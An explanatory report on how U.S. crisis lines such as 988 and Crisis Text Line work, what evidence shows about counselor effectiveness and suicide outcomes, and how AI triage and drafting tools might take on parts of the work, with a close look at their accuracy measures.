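# Human and AI division of labour in crisis support services

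## How a crisis line works, and which tasks could be shared with AI

A crisis line, also called a helpline or hotline, lets people in acute distress call, text or chat with a trained responder immediately. In the United States, the national service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which adopted its three-digit number in July 2022 and links more than 200 independent local centers. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, funds and oversees it, and a nonprofit, Vibrant Emotional Health, runs the network. The counselors who answer are paid staff or volunteers, and their callers include people who text or chat.

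Demand has grown faster than many centers can hire, and some crisis lines have begun to explore artificial intelligence. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* (Crawford, Earle and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are looking at software that estimates suicide risk, identifies the caller's problem, tracks what counselors do and reminds them of steps. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and reply in ordinary language, could also talk to callers. Which of these uses makes sense depends on what the work involves. 988 publishes its procedures in detail, so this section follows one 988 contact (a single call, text conversation or chat) from beginning to end.

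### From arrival to answer

Someone who dials 988 hears an automated greeting and chooses between the Veterans Crisis Line, Spanish-language help and a local center. Someone who opens a chat on the website first fills in a short survey, which asks for their zip code and whether they are having thoughts of suicide, among other things. *Capacity and Federal Assessment of the 988 Lifeline* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how contacts reach a center. The system routes calls by the caller's approximate location, texts by the phone number's area code and chats by zip code. If no local counselor picks up within about 2 minutes for a call, or 5 minutes for a text or chat, a national backup center takes over. Backup counselors usually know less about services near the caller. They also work only in English, so Spanish-language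 contacts stay in their own queue however long the wait is.

SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* measures waiting time only after a person has chosen a service. It counts abandonment, when a caller leaves before a counselor answers, from the same point, so neither figure includes people who give up during the greeting or the survey.

Federal rules already limit what software may do at this stage. SAMHSA's quality plan for the 988 network, *Saving Lives in America* (2024), requires trained, live counselors to answer contacts. Centers may not use answering services, voicemail or untrained receptionists. The plan also restricts triage, the sorting of waiting contacts so that counselors reach the most urgent first. States that run their own call-routing platforms may not ask callers to rate their own distress, but state text platforms must copy 988's existing triage process, including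 its survey questions and queue structure.

### The conversation

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) sets out what a counselor must do next, and its *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) defines the terms. Counselors must raise suicide in every conversation, whatever the caller's stated reason for getting in touch. The guide gives two prompts, one about thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and one about any action the person has taken today to harm themselves. Counselors can change the wording as long as they learn the same things. The guide recommends asking within roughly the first five minutes of a call or the first five to seven messages of a chat, because a caller may already have begun an attempt.

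If the caller reports recent thoughts of suicide, the counselor must carry out a risk assessment, using questions and judgment to estimate how likely the caller is to attempt suicide and how soon. The 988 Lifeline organizes the assessment around four subjects: desire to die, intent, capability, and buffers (whatever protects the person, such as ties to other people). The counselor must explore some elements with every suicidal caller and others only when relevant. The most serious finding is imminent risk. Under 988's definition, a person is at imminent risk when center staff believe, from what they have learned, that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. Staff make this judgment in a few minutes, often over text. A stated desire and intent to die, together with the capability to carry it through, can be enough.

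Counselor and caller then work on the problem that prompted the contact and on a safety plan, ideally a written one. The plan lists warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends and professionals to turn to, and steps that make the person's surroundings safer. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) summarizes research in which two-thirds of callers reported making a plan with their counselor. Those callers were more likely to say that 988 had helped and had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The plan may not fully explain this difference, because callers who are able to make one may have been in a better state to begin with.

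### Emergency dispatch

Emergency dispatch means sending police or an ambulance to a caller. The policy treats dispatch without consent as a last resort. Counselors must first try to involve the person in securing their own safety and use the least invasive measure that will work. The counselor must request dispatch, with or without consent, if that fails and the person at imminent risk cannot or will not act to stay safe, or if a suicide attempt is already under way.

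*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) pools reports that crisis centers sent to Vibrant, Drapeau's employer, for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Counselors dispatched emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0 percent. The same centers classed 66,209 calls, about 3.4 percent, as imminent risk. Of these, 25.3 percent ended in voluntary dispatch and 24.8 percent in involuntary dispatch, and in another 8.4 percent responders could not find the person. Dispatch rates vary widely between centers, ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 percent of calls in an older sample of four. Drapeau also warns that centers record these events differently.

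A counselor can share the decision to send responders with a supervisor, who must be reachable at all hours and ideally approves the dispatch before the counselor requests it. The center then has to confirm that responders reached the person. A supervisor reviews every dispatch afterward, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a less invasive approach could have worked.

The policy took effect in December 2022, and 988 last revised it on June 27, 2024. Its next review was due on May 27, 2026, but 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page still presents the 2024 text, which has no clause on AI, as the policy.

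### After the conversation

The counselor writes a contact record covering the risk assessment, the reasons for the contact, demographic details, the outcome, any services the counselor offered and the caller's consent to a referral. Callers who agree to follow-up should hear from the center at least twice. Behavioral Health Link's *988 Requirements for Follow Up* (2025) calls for at least three attempts if the person does not pick up, at least one of them on a different day. The follow-up counselor reassesses suicide risk and reviews the safety plan.

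Supervisors also check ordinary conversations. At the Veterans Crisis Line, which the Department of Veterans Affairs runs, monitors listen in silently and mark each conversation against 48 standards, such as whether the responder assessed suicide risk correctly.

### Who answers, and how many people get through

Counselors on crisis lines range from university students to trained therapists, according to Crawford and colleagues. 988 requires all of them to pass self-paced online courses, which cover safety assessment and the use of involuntary dispatch. Counselors who handle texts and chats take additional training, and centers add their own programs. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the workforce, based on a mid-2025 survey of leaders at 159 of the 206 centers. Three-quarters of centers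 employed only paid counselors, and nearly all the rest mixed paid staff with volunteers. The median center had 20 counselors. Of the leaders who gave an ideal staffing level, 71 percent said their center was below it, and 89 percent of all respondents had difficulty getting the money to hire. The leaders made these estimates themselves and had some reason to report a shortage.

KFF, a health policy research group, counts 23.3 million contacts between the launch of 988 in July 2022 and March 2026 in *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Monthly volume has often approached or passed 700,000 since late 2025, compared with 277,407 in the month before the launch. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) puts the total for fiscal 2025, which ended that September, at 7.4 million, 23 percent more than the year before. The table combines figures from the two GAO publications.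 Its answer rates and waits are the lowest and highest monthly averages in the year.

| 988, fiscal 2025 | Phone | Text | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Answer rate | 89–90% | 95–99% | 77–95% |
| Average wait | about 30 seconds | about 1–9 minutes | about 1–5 minutes |
| Average conversation, September 2025 | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Share that local centers answered, September 2025 | 83% | 43% | 39% |

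Phone callers who get through do so quickly, but about one in ten calls, roughly half a million over the year, does not get through. Some of those callers changed their minds or lost the connection, but SAMHSA's target is for each center to keep that share under 5 percent. On text and chat, the problem is the wait. An average text conversation takes a counselor nearly four times as long as a phone call, and although some counselors handle more than one at once, a surge in volume soon backs up the queue. The average wait for a text passed 12 minutes in the summer of 2024.

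Crisis lines can respond to these numbers by hiring as well as by using software. The Veterans Crisis Line, which has about 1,150 responders of its own, answered 99 percent of roughly 1.07 million calls in fiscal 2025, after an average wait of 8.6 seconds.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

AI can take part in each of these tasks to four degrees. It can prepare information that a person then uses. It can suggest a decision or a piece of text, as a copilot does when it drafts replies that a counselor may send, edit or discard. It can act while a person is able to stop it, or it can act alone. The entries below are possibilities, whether or not any crisis line has tried them.

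| Task | Prepares information | Suggests | Acts while a person can stop it | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the queue | Shows survey answers beside each waiting contact | Marks whom to answer next | Reorders the queue; a supervisor can reverse it | Reorders the queue with nobody watching |
| Replying | Summarizes the conversation so far | Drafts a reply | Sends its reply unless the counselor halts it | Converses with the caller |
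| Risk assessment | Lists subjects not yet covered | Proposes a risk level | Records a level that the counselor can change | Sets the level and acts on it |
| Safety planning | Finds services near the caller | Drafts a plan from the conversation | Sends the plan unless the counselor stops it | Makes the plan with the caller |
| Emergency dispatch | Gathers location and other details | Recommends dispatch to a supervisor | Starts a request that a supervisor can cancel | Contacts emergency services itself |
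| Notes | Transcribes the call | Drafts the contact record | Files a record that the counselor can reopen | Files the record without review |
| Follow-up | Lists who agreed and when a contact is due | Drafts a check-in message | Sends the message unless a counselor stops it | Holds the follow-up conversation |
| Supervision | Picks out conversations for review | Proposes scores | Enters scores that a supervisor can overturn | Grades counselors |

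Handover, the transfer of a caller from an AI system to a human, is a separate task only when the caller is already talking with the AI system.

Nobody yet knows how many crisis lines use AI, or to which of these degrees. Crawford and colleagues are studying this with a scoping review, a survey of what has been published on a question. After removing duplicates from a search of seven databases, they had 3,380 records to screen, and they expected results by winter 2027. They will record whether each system runs autonomously or keeps a human in the loop. The four degrees are more specific, since a counselor who reads a transcript and a supervisor who has seconds to cancel a dispatch are both in the loop. The review excludes chatbots with no tie to a crisis line, so it won't cover the general-purpose assistants that some people in crisis now use.

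### Three measures of accuracy

Three measures describe how well software flags high-risk contacts. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 contacts are truly high-risk, which is close to the share classed as imminent risk by the centers in Drapeau's study. A model flags 27 of those 30, along with 97 of the other 970.

Sensitivity is the share of truly high-risk contacts that a model flags. Here it is 27 of 30, or 90 percent.

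Specificity is the share of contacts that are not high-risk that a model leaves unflagged. Here it is 873 of 970, also 90 percent.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged contacts that are truly high-risk. Here it is 27 of 124, about 22 percent, so nearly four in five alerts concern someone who is not at high risk.

Positive predictive value depends on the mix of callers as well as on the model. With 200 high-risk contacts in the 1,000, this model's value would rise to about 69 percent, and with only 5 it would fall to about 4 percent. A figure from a line where many callers are suicidal will therefore overstate the same software's value on a general support line. It is also hard to establish which callers were truly at high risk, because researchers seldom learn what happened to them afterward. Studies often use a counselor's judgment as the standard instead, so a model that matches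 the counselors at one center may look wrong at another.

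## What human counselors achieve, and where they fall short

To judge whether AI does a crisis line's work well, we need to compare it with what counselors achieve today, and good comparisons are scarce. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, 988 centers lack data on the support callers later receive and on their mental health outcomes. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by interviewing callers and listening in on calls, and more recently by studying suicide deaths across whole populations.

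### What suicidal callers report

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults who had called the network while suicidal, when it still used its ten-digit number. The study ran from April 2020 to August 2021, during the pandemic. The researchers chose 12 centers, one for each combination of four US regions and three levels of call volume. At the end of calls, counselors asked 1,169 suicidal callers whether researchers could contact them, and 900 agreed. The researchers randomly selected 642 of them within each center and excluded 22 as ineligible, mostly because they denied having been suicidal. Of the remaining 620, 141 could not be reached and 42 declined. The interviewers, who had crisis-counseling experience but did not work at the centers, phoned an average of 13 days after the call (range 2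 to 97 days).

Just over half of these callers had attempted suicide before the call. A similar share were at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts when they rang, and about four in ten wanted to die more than they wanted to live.

Nearly all the callers (97.7 percent) said the call had helped, with 71.7 percent answering "a lot" and 26.0 percent "a little". Most (88.1 percent) also said it had stopped them from killing themselves, with 69.6 percent answering "a lot" and 18.5 percent "a little". Most of the others said the question did not apply because they had not been at risk of acting. Seven people said the call had not stopped them at all, and three said it had made things a little worse.

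Yet 40.8 percent had suicidal thoughts again before the interview. The share was 51.6 percent among callers who had been extremely likely to act and 27.9 percent among those not at all likely to. It was also higher among people already in mental health treatment, perhaps because their problems were more persistent. A 2007 study by the same group found a similar overall share, 43.2 percent. A call seems to get many people through a crisis without removing its cause, which is the case for following up. In another of the group's studies, 80 percent of the people who received follow-up calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves.

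Several features of the interview study bias its results in the counselors' favor. Counselors chose which callers to ask for an interview, so they could have passed over calls that went badly, and they never asked callers who needed emergency services. The study also leaves out callers who hung up early and anyone who died before the interview. It has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many people would have come through the same two weeks without calling.

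Because 98 percent of callers already say the call helped, a trial that measured only that share would find little benefit from an AI tool even if the tool worked. The share who say the call helped "a lot" leaves more room for improvement.

Phone results do not carry over to text and chat, where software that writes replies fits most easily. Gould and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 66.8 percent of suicidal people who used the network's chat service found it helpful, as did nearly 90 percent of texters, suicidal or not, to Crisis Text Line, a separate US service. In both surveys, nearly half of the suicidal users said they felt less suicidal by the end. The users differed, and so did the method, with an automated survey in one case and an interview in the other. If 80 percent of a chatbot's users call it helpful, that figure therefore can't show whether it does better or worse than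 counselors unless similar people are asked the same question in the same way.

### Which counselor behaviors go with better outcomes

Callers also rated their counselor on 12 behaviors, which the researchers grouped into three scales. Connection covers making the caller feel welcome, exploring feelings, empathizing, taking time to listen and not seeming distracted. Collaborative problem-solving covers working through the situation with the caller as a partner and leaving the caller feeling more capable. Safety assessment covers accurately understanding the level of risk and helping the caller talk about suicide, find ways to stay safe and recall reasons for living.

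The table gives odds ratios from Gould and colleagues. Each ratio is the factor by which the odds of an outcome change when a caller's rating rises by one point, so a ratio above 1 means the outcome becomes more likely.

| Caller's rating of the counselor | Call helped a lot, not a little | Call stopped suicide a lot, not a little | Suicidal thoughts since the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 2.09 | 1.64 | 0.76 |
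| Collaborative problem-solving | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| Safety assessment | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.87 |

All nine associations are statistically significant, and they are stronger than those for the callers' own characteristics. The table can't be used to rank the behaviors, though, because the three scales have different ranges. Callers rated connection so highly, at 13.85 out of 15 on average, that the researchers merged all scores of 12 or below. One point therefore covers a third of the remaining range on that scale, compared with a seventh on the other two scales.

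The behaviors may not have caused the outcomes. Callers rated both about two weeks later, and those who felt better may have remembered a kinder counselor. Gould and colleagues point out that good ratings also went with suicidal thoughts returning less often, which gratitude toward the counselor explains less easily. But callers whose thoughts had come back might still have judged the call more harshly in hindsight. Studies in which observers rather than callers did the scoring give better evidence. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes one in which Mishara's team listened to 1,431 calls. They found that a supportive approach and good contact went with improved mood, and that supportive, collaborative calls had fewer hang-ups.

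The more procedural parts of the job are more weakly linked to caller outcomes. Callers who had made a plan for a future crisis rated the call more highly, but their suicidal thoughts returned about as often as other callers' did. Referral to mental health care was not significantly linked to any of the three outcomes. Many callers don't follow through on a referral, at least at first. In an earlier study of 654 callers, 41.9 percent had followed through after about two weeks.

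Looking up services is one of the easiest counselor tasks to hand to software, but these results give little reason to expect that faster referrals alone would change how callers fare. They do give a reason to watch how a tool affects the counselor's attention, since counselors who seem distracted score lower on the connection scale.

### What two reviews found

Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and May 2018. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2005 to September 2025 and includes 24 studies of easily accessible services, 16 of them on phone or text support. Both reviews conclude that callers tend to be less distressed or less suicidal by the end of a contact, but that the main weakness of the evidence is how few studies compared callers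 with anyone else. Hoffberg and colleagues rated about four in five studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk.

Callers can be less distressed on average even if many of them do not improve. Spahn and colleagues describe the phone results as consistently positive, but one of the nine phone studies, of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centers in Quebec, looks more mixed in Hoffberg and colleagues' account. Observers scored suicidal urgency from 1 to 7. It fell significantly overall, but it fell in only 16 percent of calls, stayed the same in 76 percent and rose in 7.8 percent. Some callers may have started too low on the scale to fall any further. The two accounts also differ on a Dutch chat service. Spahn and colleagues count its results as comparable to the phone, while Hoffberg and colleagues report that 20.2 percent of its users seemed to feel better and 33.1 percent did not.

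On another Dutch service, a moderated forum, suicidal people wrote to each other instead of to a counselor. Of the 106 users who answered a survey, about 35 percent felt better afterward, 53 percent felt no different and 12 percent felt worse. The sample is small, but the results are a reason not to assume that sympathetic text is enough.

Evidence about later outcomes is more limited, which Hoffberg and colleagues attribute largely to dropout. The one-week follow-up in Quebec reached 8.7 percent of the original sample. A US study that called people back after about 13 days reached only half. The Veterans Crisis Line avoided the problem by linking its records to veterans' medical files. Among 13,444 callers whom responders referred in 2010, 91 percent of those who had used veterans' health care before, and 71 percent of those who had not, came in for care within seven days. Most crisis lines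 cannot do this, because many callers stay anonymous and no single health system treats them.

### Whether 988 has reduced suicide deaths

Comparing deaths among people who call a helpline with deaths among people who don't is a misleading way to judge whether it works. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a Hong Kong study that matched older users of a telephone helpline to coroners' records and found a suicide rate 2.6 times that of older people in general. It was the only study they rated at low risk of bias, and they interpreted the result as a sign that the helpline reaches people in danger, not that calling does harm.

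In a research letter published in JAMA in April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena estimated how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide if 988 had never launched. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that they used US death records from January 1999 onward and a time-series model, which carries past trends and seasonal cycles forward. The model predicted 39,901 deaths between July 2022 and December 2024. The records show 35,529 deaths, 4,372 fewer, a difference of 11.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 8.7 to 13.1 percent).

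The researchers then looked for signs that 988 was responsible. Youth suicides were 18.2 percent below the forecast in the ten states where answered calls had grown most (by 146 percent), and 10.6 percent below it in the ten where calls had grown least (by 24 percent). The drop was smaller, at 4.5 percent, among people over 65, who use 988 less. Cancer deaths, which a crisis line should not affect, did not change significantly, and youth suicides did not fall similarly in England, which had no comparable launch. Leaving the pandemic years out of the baseline made little difference to the results.

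The estimate of lives saved still depends on the forecast. If the long rise in youth suicide was about to level off anyway, the estimate would include that leveling. The comparison between states is also mixed evidence, because states where calls barely grew still saw most of the decline. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University who was not involved in the study, adds that states with high uptake may have been investing more in suicide prevention generally.

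A second study, *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026), found a much less hopeful result. Before July 2022, some states failed to answer far more of their own calls than others. If answering calls prevents suicides, those states should have seen the largest fall in suicides once they answered more. They did go on to answer many more calls, but the researchers found no detectable reduction in deaths and say their estimates are precise enough to rule out even a modest one in the short run.

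The two findings can both be right. Comparing states misses any effect that 988 had equally everywhere, such as the effect of giving people a number they could remember. Calls that a state's own centers missed could also reach a backup center elsewhere, so Hansen and colleagues were partly comparing local answers with distant ones. Their outcome was also broader than deaths among young people. Still, their result weighs against the assumption that answering more contacts, whether by hiring or by using software, will lower the suicide rate.

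It is unclear from recent figures whether 988 reduces suicides. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that suicides at all ages peaked in 2022, declined through 2024 and then, according to provisional data, rose by nearly 250 in 2025, while 988's volume kept growing.

### Testing AI without leaving callers unanswered

A randomized trial could in principle settle what counselors achieve, but it would have to leave some callers unanswered, and no crisis line could defend doing that to people who may be about to attempt suicide. Researchers would also struggle to trace those callers, who would have given neither a name nor consent.

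A trial would also have to be very large. Suppose one caller in 1,000 dies by suicide within a year, a little above the rate among older men in the Hong Kong study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in these deaths, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the trial would need about 350,000 people in each group. The 988 line receives roughly 350,000 contacts in two weeks, but the researchers would have to match every person to death records.

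Testing a change within a crisis line is much easier than testing the line itself, because every caller still reaches a counselor. Hoffberg and colleagues describe the leading example, a trial by Gould's group of a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training. The network introduced the course in stages in 2008 and 2009, with counselors still waiting for it as the comparison group, and observers rated 1,507 calls. Callers who reached a trained counselor had 74 percent higher odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call. They also seemed less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. The trained counselors were no more likely than the others to ask about suicide plans, intent or past attempts, so the benefit probably did not come from more complete risk questioning.

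A copilot or a triage tool could go through the same kind of trial, with centers adopting it in random order. The trial needs a comparison group. The Dutch crisis line 113 trained some of its chat counselors in motivational interviewing, a technique for drawing out a person's own reasons to change. People who chatted with the trained counselors reported fewer suicidal thoughts afterward, but so did people who chatted with the other counselors, and Spahn and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups. Had the line measured only the trained counselors, it would have credited the training with an improvement that was happening anyway. Vendors' before-and-after scores for an AI tool can mislead readers in the same way.

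Software that talks to callers on its own is harder to test, because callers in the AI group would lose a counselor whose help they value. A more defensible first trial would enroll people who already face a long wait and let them keep their place in the queue. Someone would still need to watch for harm, because a poor reply could make a caller hang up before a counselor answers.

### Where counselors fall short

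Interviews with willing callers show counselors close to their best. Silent monitoring, in which observers listen to calls as they happen, also catches the bad calls. Mishara's team monitored calls to the Hopeline Network, the forerunner of 988, in 2003 and 2004. Hoffberg and colleagues report that helpers never asked 50.5 percent of callers whether they were thinking about suicide. Helpers fell below minimum standards in 15.6 percent of calls, for instance by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide. In two others, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue because the helper had not done so for a caller at imminent risk.

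Four calls in 1,431 is about 0.3 percent, so such failures are very hard to study. A sample the size of Gould and colleagues' 437 interviews would contain about one on average and often none, and a caller who had been treated that way might well refuse an interview. Likewise, a chatbot that performs well in a few hundred test conversations could still fail this badly as often as those helpers did, or more often.

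Those calls are more than 20 years old, and 988 now requires counselors to raise suicide in every conversation. Monitoring from 2014 suggests that practice had improved by then, though not completely. Ramchand's team listened to 241 calls at ten accredited hotlines in California. Counselors at centers in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77 percent of calls, compared with 52 percent at the other hotlines. They asked about past attempts in only 27 percent, although some callers may have given them no reason to ask. Software can at least check transcripts for questions that counselors failed to ask.

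Quality also depends on which center answers the call. In the California study, the figure for reduced caller distress averaged 43 percent but ranged from 28 to 64 percent across centers. One center put 26 percent of its callers on hold, and at least one put none on hold.

Experience seems to account for some of the unevenness. Among the Quebec helpers, suicide risk rose during 5.4 percent of calls taken by those with at least 140 hours of call experience, compared with 12.2 percent for newer helpers. Volunteers and paid staff did equally well overall. In a US study of 491 callers at imminent risk, however, volunteers were more likely to send emergency services without the caller's cooperation, and helpers who worked more shifts each week were less likely to. Hoffberg and colleagues caution that paid staff may simply have more hours or better training. "As good as a human counselor" is an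 imprecise standard, because software that matched a new volunteer would still do much worse than an experienced one.

Some callers may also benefit less than others. In Gould and colleagues' interviews, 42.9 percent of Asian callers said the call had helped a lot, compared with about 70 percent or more in the other groups. The interviews included only 21 Asian callers, and the researchers suggest that anti-Asian discrimination during the pandemic may have left them with worries a single call could not ease.

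The most obvious failure is that roughly one in ten calls to 988 goes unanswered. The outcome figures above exclude those callers, as well as people who never try to contact 988. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more said they would look to generative AI for mental health support than to 988. Many respondents to another recent survey worried that contacting 988 could lead to forced hospitalization.

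## Deciding who is answered first

When more people are waiting than counselors can answer, a crisis line has to choose whom to take next. Many lines answer in order of arrival, which is simple but can leave someone close to a suicide attempt waiting behind people with less urgent needs. Triage software reads each person's first messages and moves the people who seem to be at highest risk to the front.

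Using software to decide who is answered first suits text and chat, where people write something before a counselor joins them. A phone caller on hold gives the software almost nothing to analyze. Sorting the queue doesn't add counselor time, so moving one person up makes the people they pass wait longer.

### Three versions at Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line has sorted its queue with software since it opened in 2013. Staff began with a list of 50 words, such as "suicide", chosen mostly by instinct, that they expected people at high risk to use. If any of these words appeared in a texter's opening messages, the software marked the conversation orange and put it at the top of the queue. *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, a Crisis Text Line post from July 2017, reports that the list flagged people who used a listed word while explaining that they were not suicidal, and missed people who described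 an immediate danger in other words.

The replacement learned from past conversations which words and phrases go with high risk. It used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a phrase and an outcome occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log₂ [ P(phrase and high risk) / ( P(phrase) × P(high risk) ) ]

If a phrase appears in 1 percent of all conversations but 4 percent of high-risk ones, it appears in high-risk conversations four times as often as chance would predict, so it scores log₂ 4, or 2. A phrase equally common in both groups scores 0. Because the software scores whole phrases as well as single words, it can learn that people often mention suicide when they are grieving for someone else.

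Crisis Text Line tested this version on more than 45,000 new conversations and reported 90.2 percent accuracy, with 52 percent fewer false alarms than the word list and a miss rate 13 percent lower. Accuracy is a poor measure when few texters are at high risk. If 2 percent are at imminent risk, software that flags nobody is right 98 percent of the time. If the word list had missed 30 of every 100 high-risk texters, a 13 percent cut would still leave about 26. The main gain was a shorter priority queue, which also helps the high-risk texters in it.

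Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, published after a viral Instagram post brought record volume on December 1, 2017, describes a third version of the service's model. This version combined several deep neural networks, which can take account of the words around a phrase, and drew on 65 million messages. Crisis Text Line reported that the model identified 86 percent of people at severe imminent risk and allowed the service to answer 94 percent of high-risk texters in under five minutes. The 86 percent figure is the model's sensitivity, but *Detecting Crisis* does not report its specificity. Sensitivity alone is not enough to judge the model, because one that flagged everyone would reach 100 percent and be useless for deciding whom to answer first.

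The strongest evidence that the sorting helps comes from surges. The service's data chief told Caring Magazine that in the two days after a US election, volume rose fourfold, but high-risk texters still got a reply in 39 seconds on average. That average covers only texters the software flagged, so it does not show how long the high-risk texters it missed had to wait.

Crisis Text Line still sorts its queue this way. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on April 17, automated processes may help set the order in which texters reach a volunteer, according to urgency. The service handled more than 1.5 million contacts in 2025, its highest total, according to its *Annual Trends*. *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* repeats the earlier figure of 86 percent for the algorithm's effectiveness, although by then the service had more than 200 million messages to learn from,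 three times as much data as before. Either the additional data made no difference or the service had not updated the figure.

Software does not write the replies there. Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct* forbids volunteers to use outside AI to draft messages.

### What the training label leaves out

A triage model is trained on labeled conversations. At Crisis Text Line, counselors supplied the labels in a survey after each conversation. The 2017 phrase model was trained on texters whom counselors had rated high-risk, while the neural networks were trained on every conversation that counselors had tagged "Suicide", a broader group. In an article for Interconnected, Crisis Text Line estimates that about a quarter of its conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and that fewer than 1 percent of those need emergency services. A model trained on the broader tag gets good at recognizing people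 who will talk about suicide, which is easier than picking out the few who may act that night.

A counselor's label also records only what came out in the conversation. If the counselor never asked about suicide, a common lapse in the calls that Mishara's team monitored, a suicidal person can enter the training data as an example of low risk. People who gave up before anyone answered have no label, so a triage model has no examples of the outcome it is supposed to prevent.

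The software's flags may also influence the labels. A counselor who sees a conversation flagged orange may ask about suicide sooner and more thoroughly, and so be more likely to tag it. Crisis Text Line feeds those tags back into the model, which could then look more accurate without getting better at finding people it used to miss.

Counselors' labels are noisy even without that effect. Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues (2024), in *FAIIR*, built software that assigns topics such as suicide, abuse or grief to text conversations at Kids Help Phone, a Canadian service. Expert reviewers agreed with the software's tags more often than with the counselors' original ones, even though the software had learned from those counselors. With several hundred thousand conversations to learn from, the software is little affected by one counselor's mistake, but it would learn a mistake that most counselors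 make.

Keyword lists are still in use. The priority flag in the Kids Help Phone data came from a Crisis Text Line algorithm that responds to any of 56 English or 73 French words. It put 13 percent of conversations in the high-risk group and the other 87 percent in the medium-risk group.

### A crisis filter at a telehealth company

The best-documented triage model comes not from a crisis line but from Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online. Its patients can message their care team. Most messages concern things like appointments and prescriptions, but some patients write in a crisis. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company found those messages with a system called CMD-1.

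The system first checks each message for any of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness", and sets aside messages that contain none. A logistic regression then gives each word or short phrase in the remaining messages a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability that the message needs a crisis specialist. If the probability is above a threshold, the message appears in a Slack channel, where a specialist reads it and marks whether it was flagged correctly.

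The threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm. The team asked six people how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss, and after discussion settled on 20. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the model's probabilities are accurate, it is worth flagging any message with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8 percent) of being a crisis. CMD-1 was trained on a sample in which nearly a third of messages were crises, compared with about 1 in 200 in daily use, and the team ended up using a cutoff of 1 percent.

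Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) quotes Swaminathan, who led data science at Cerebral, arguing that the people who use a model should choose this cutoff, rather than the people who build it. For CMD-1, he said, that meant the clinical teams. In practice, the six people who chose it were clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, and no patients took part.

In October 2022 the team ran the system on 102,471 messages from patients. The reported sensitivity and specificity were both 97 percent, and the positive predictive value was 66 percent. The specificity covers only the 9,795 messages that got past the word filter. The paper gives two figures for the number of crises the filter discarded, 28 in a table and 4 in the review of errors. The sensitivity of the whole system is about 97 percent if 4 is correct and about 93 percent if 28 is.

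Both counts could be too low. Specialists learned of a missed crisis only if someone else at the company noticed the message and passed it on, and the team counted every other unflagged message as correctly ignored. That is reasonable for a company whose staff read the messages anyway, but it would not work for a line where people leave the queue before anyone reads their messages.

An earlier test suggests that a crisis line should expect worse results. It used messages that patients had sent in the week before a known crisis, mixed with a random sample. The model caught 99 percent of the crises, but its specificity was only 12 percent, so it also flagged 88 percent of the messages that were not crises. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the gap to the ordinary messages. Someone thanking staff for help with an appointment is easy to rule out. It is much harder to rule out a distressed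 person who is not in crisis, and nearly everyone who contacts a crisis line is distressed.

Before CMD-1, messages waited over 9 hours on average, or over 10 according to Stanford HAI. With it, the median time until a specialist reviewed a flagged message was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that delay came from the software, which checked for new messages every 10 minutes. Specialists then took about a minute or less. The comparison is loose because the earlier figure is an average for chat messages in general, while the later one is a median for crises. Both also stop when a specialist looks at the message, which may be some time before anyone reaches the patient.

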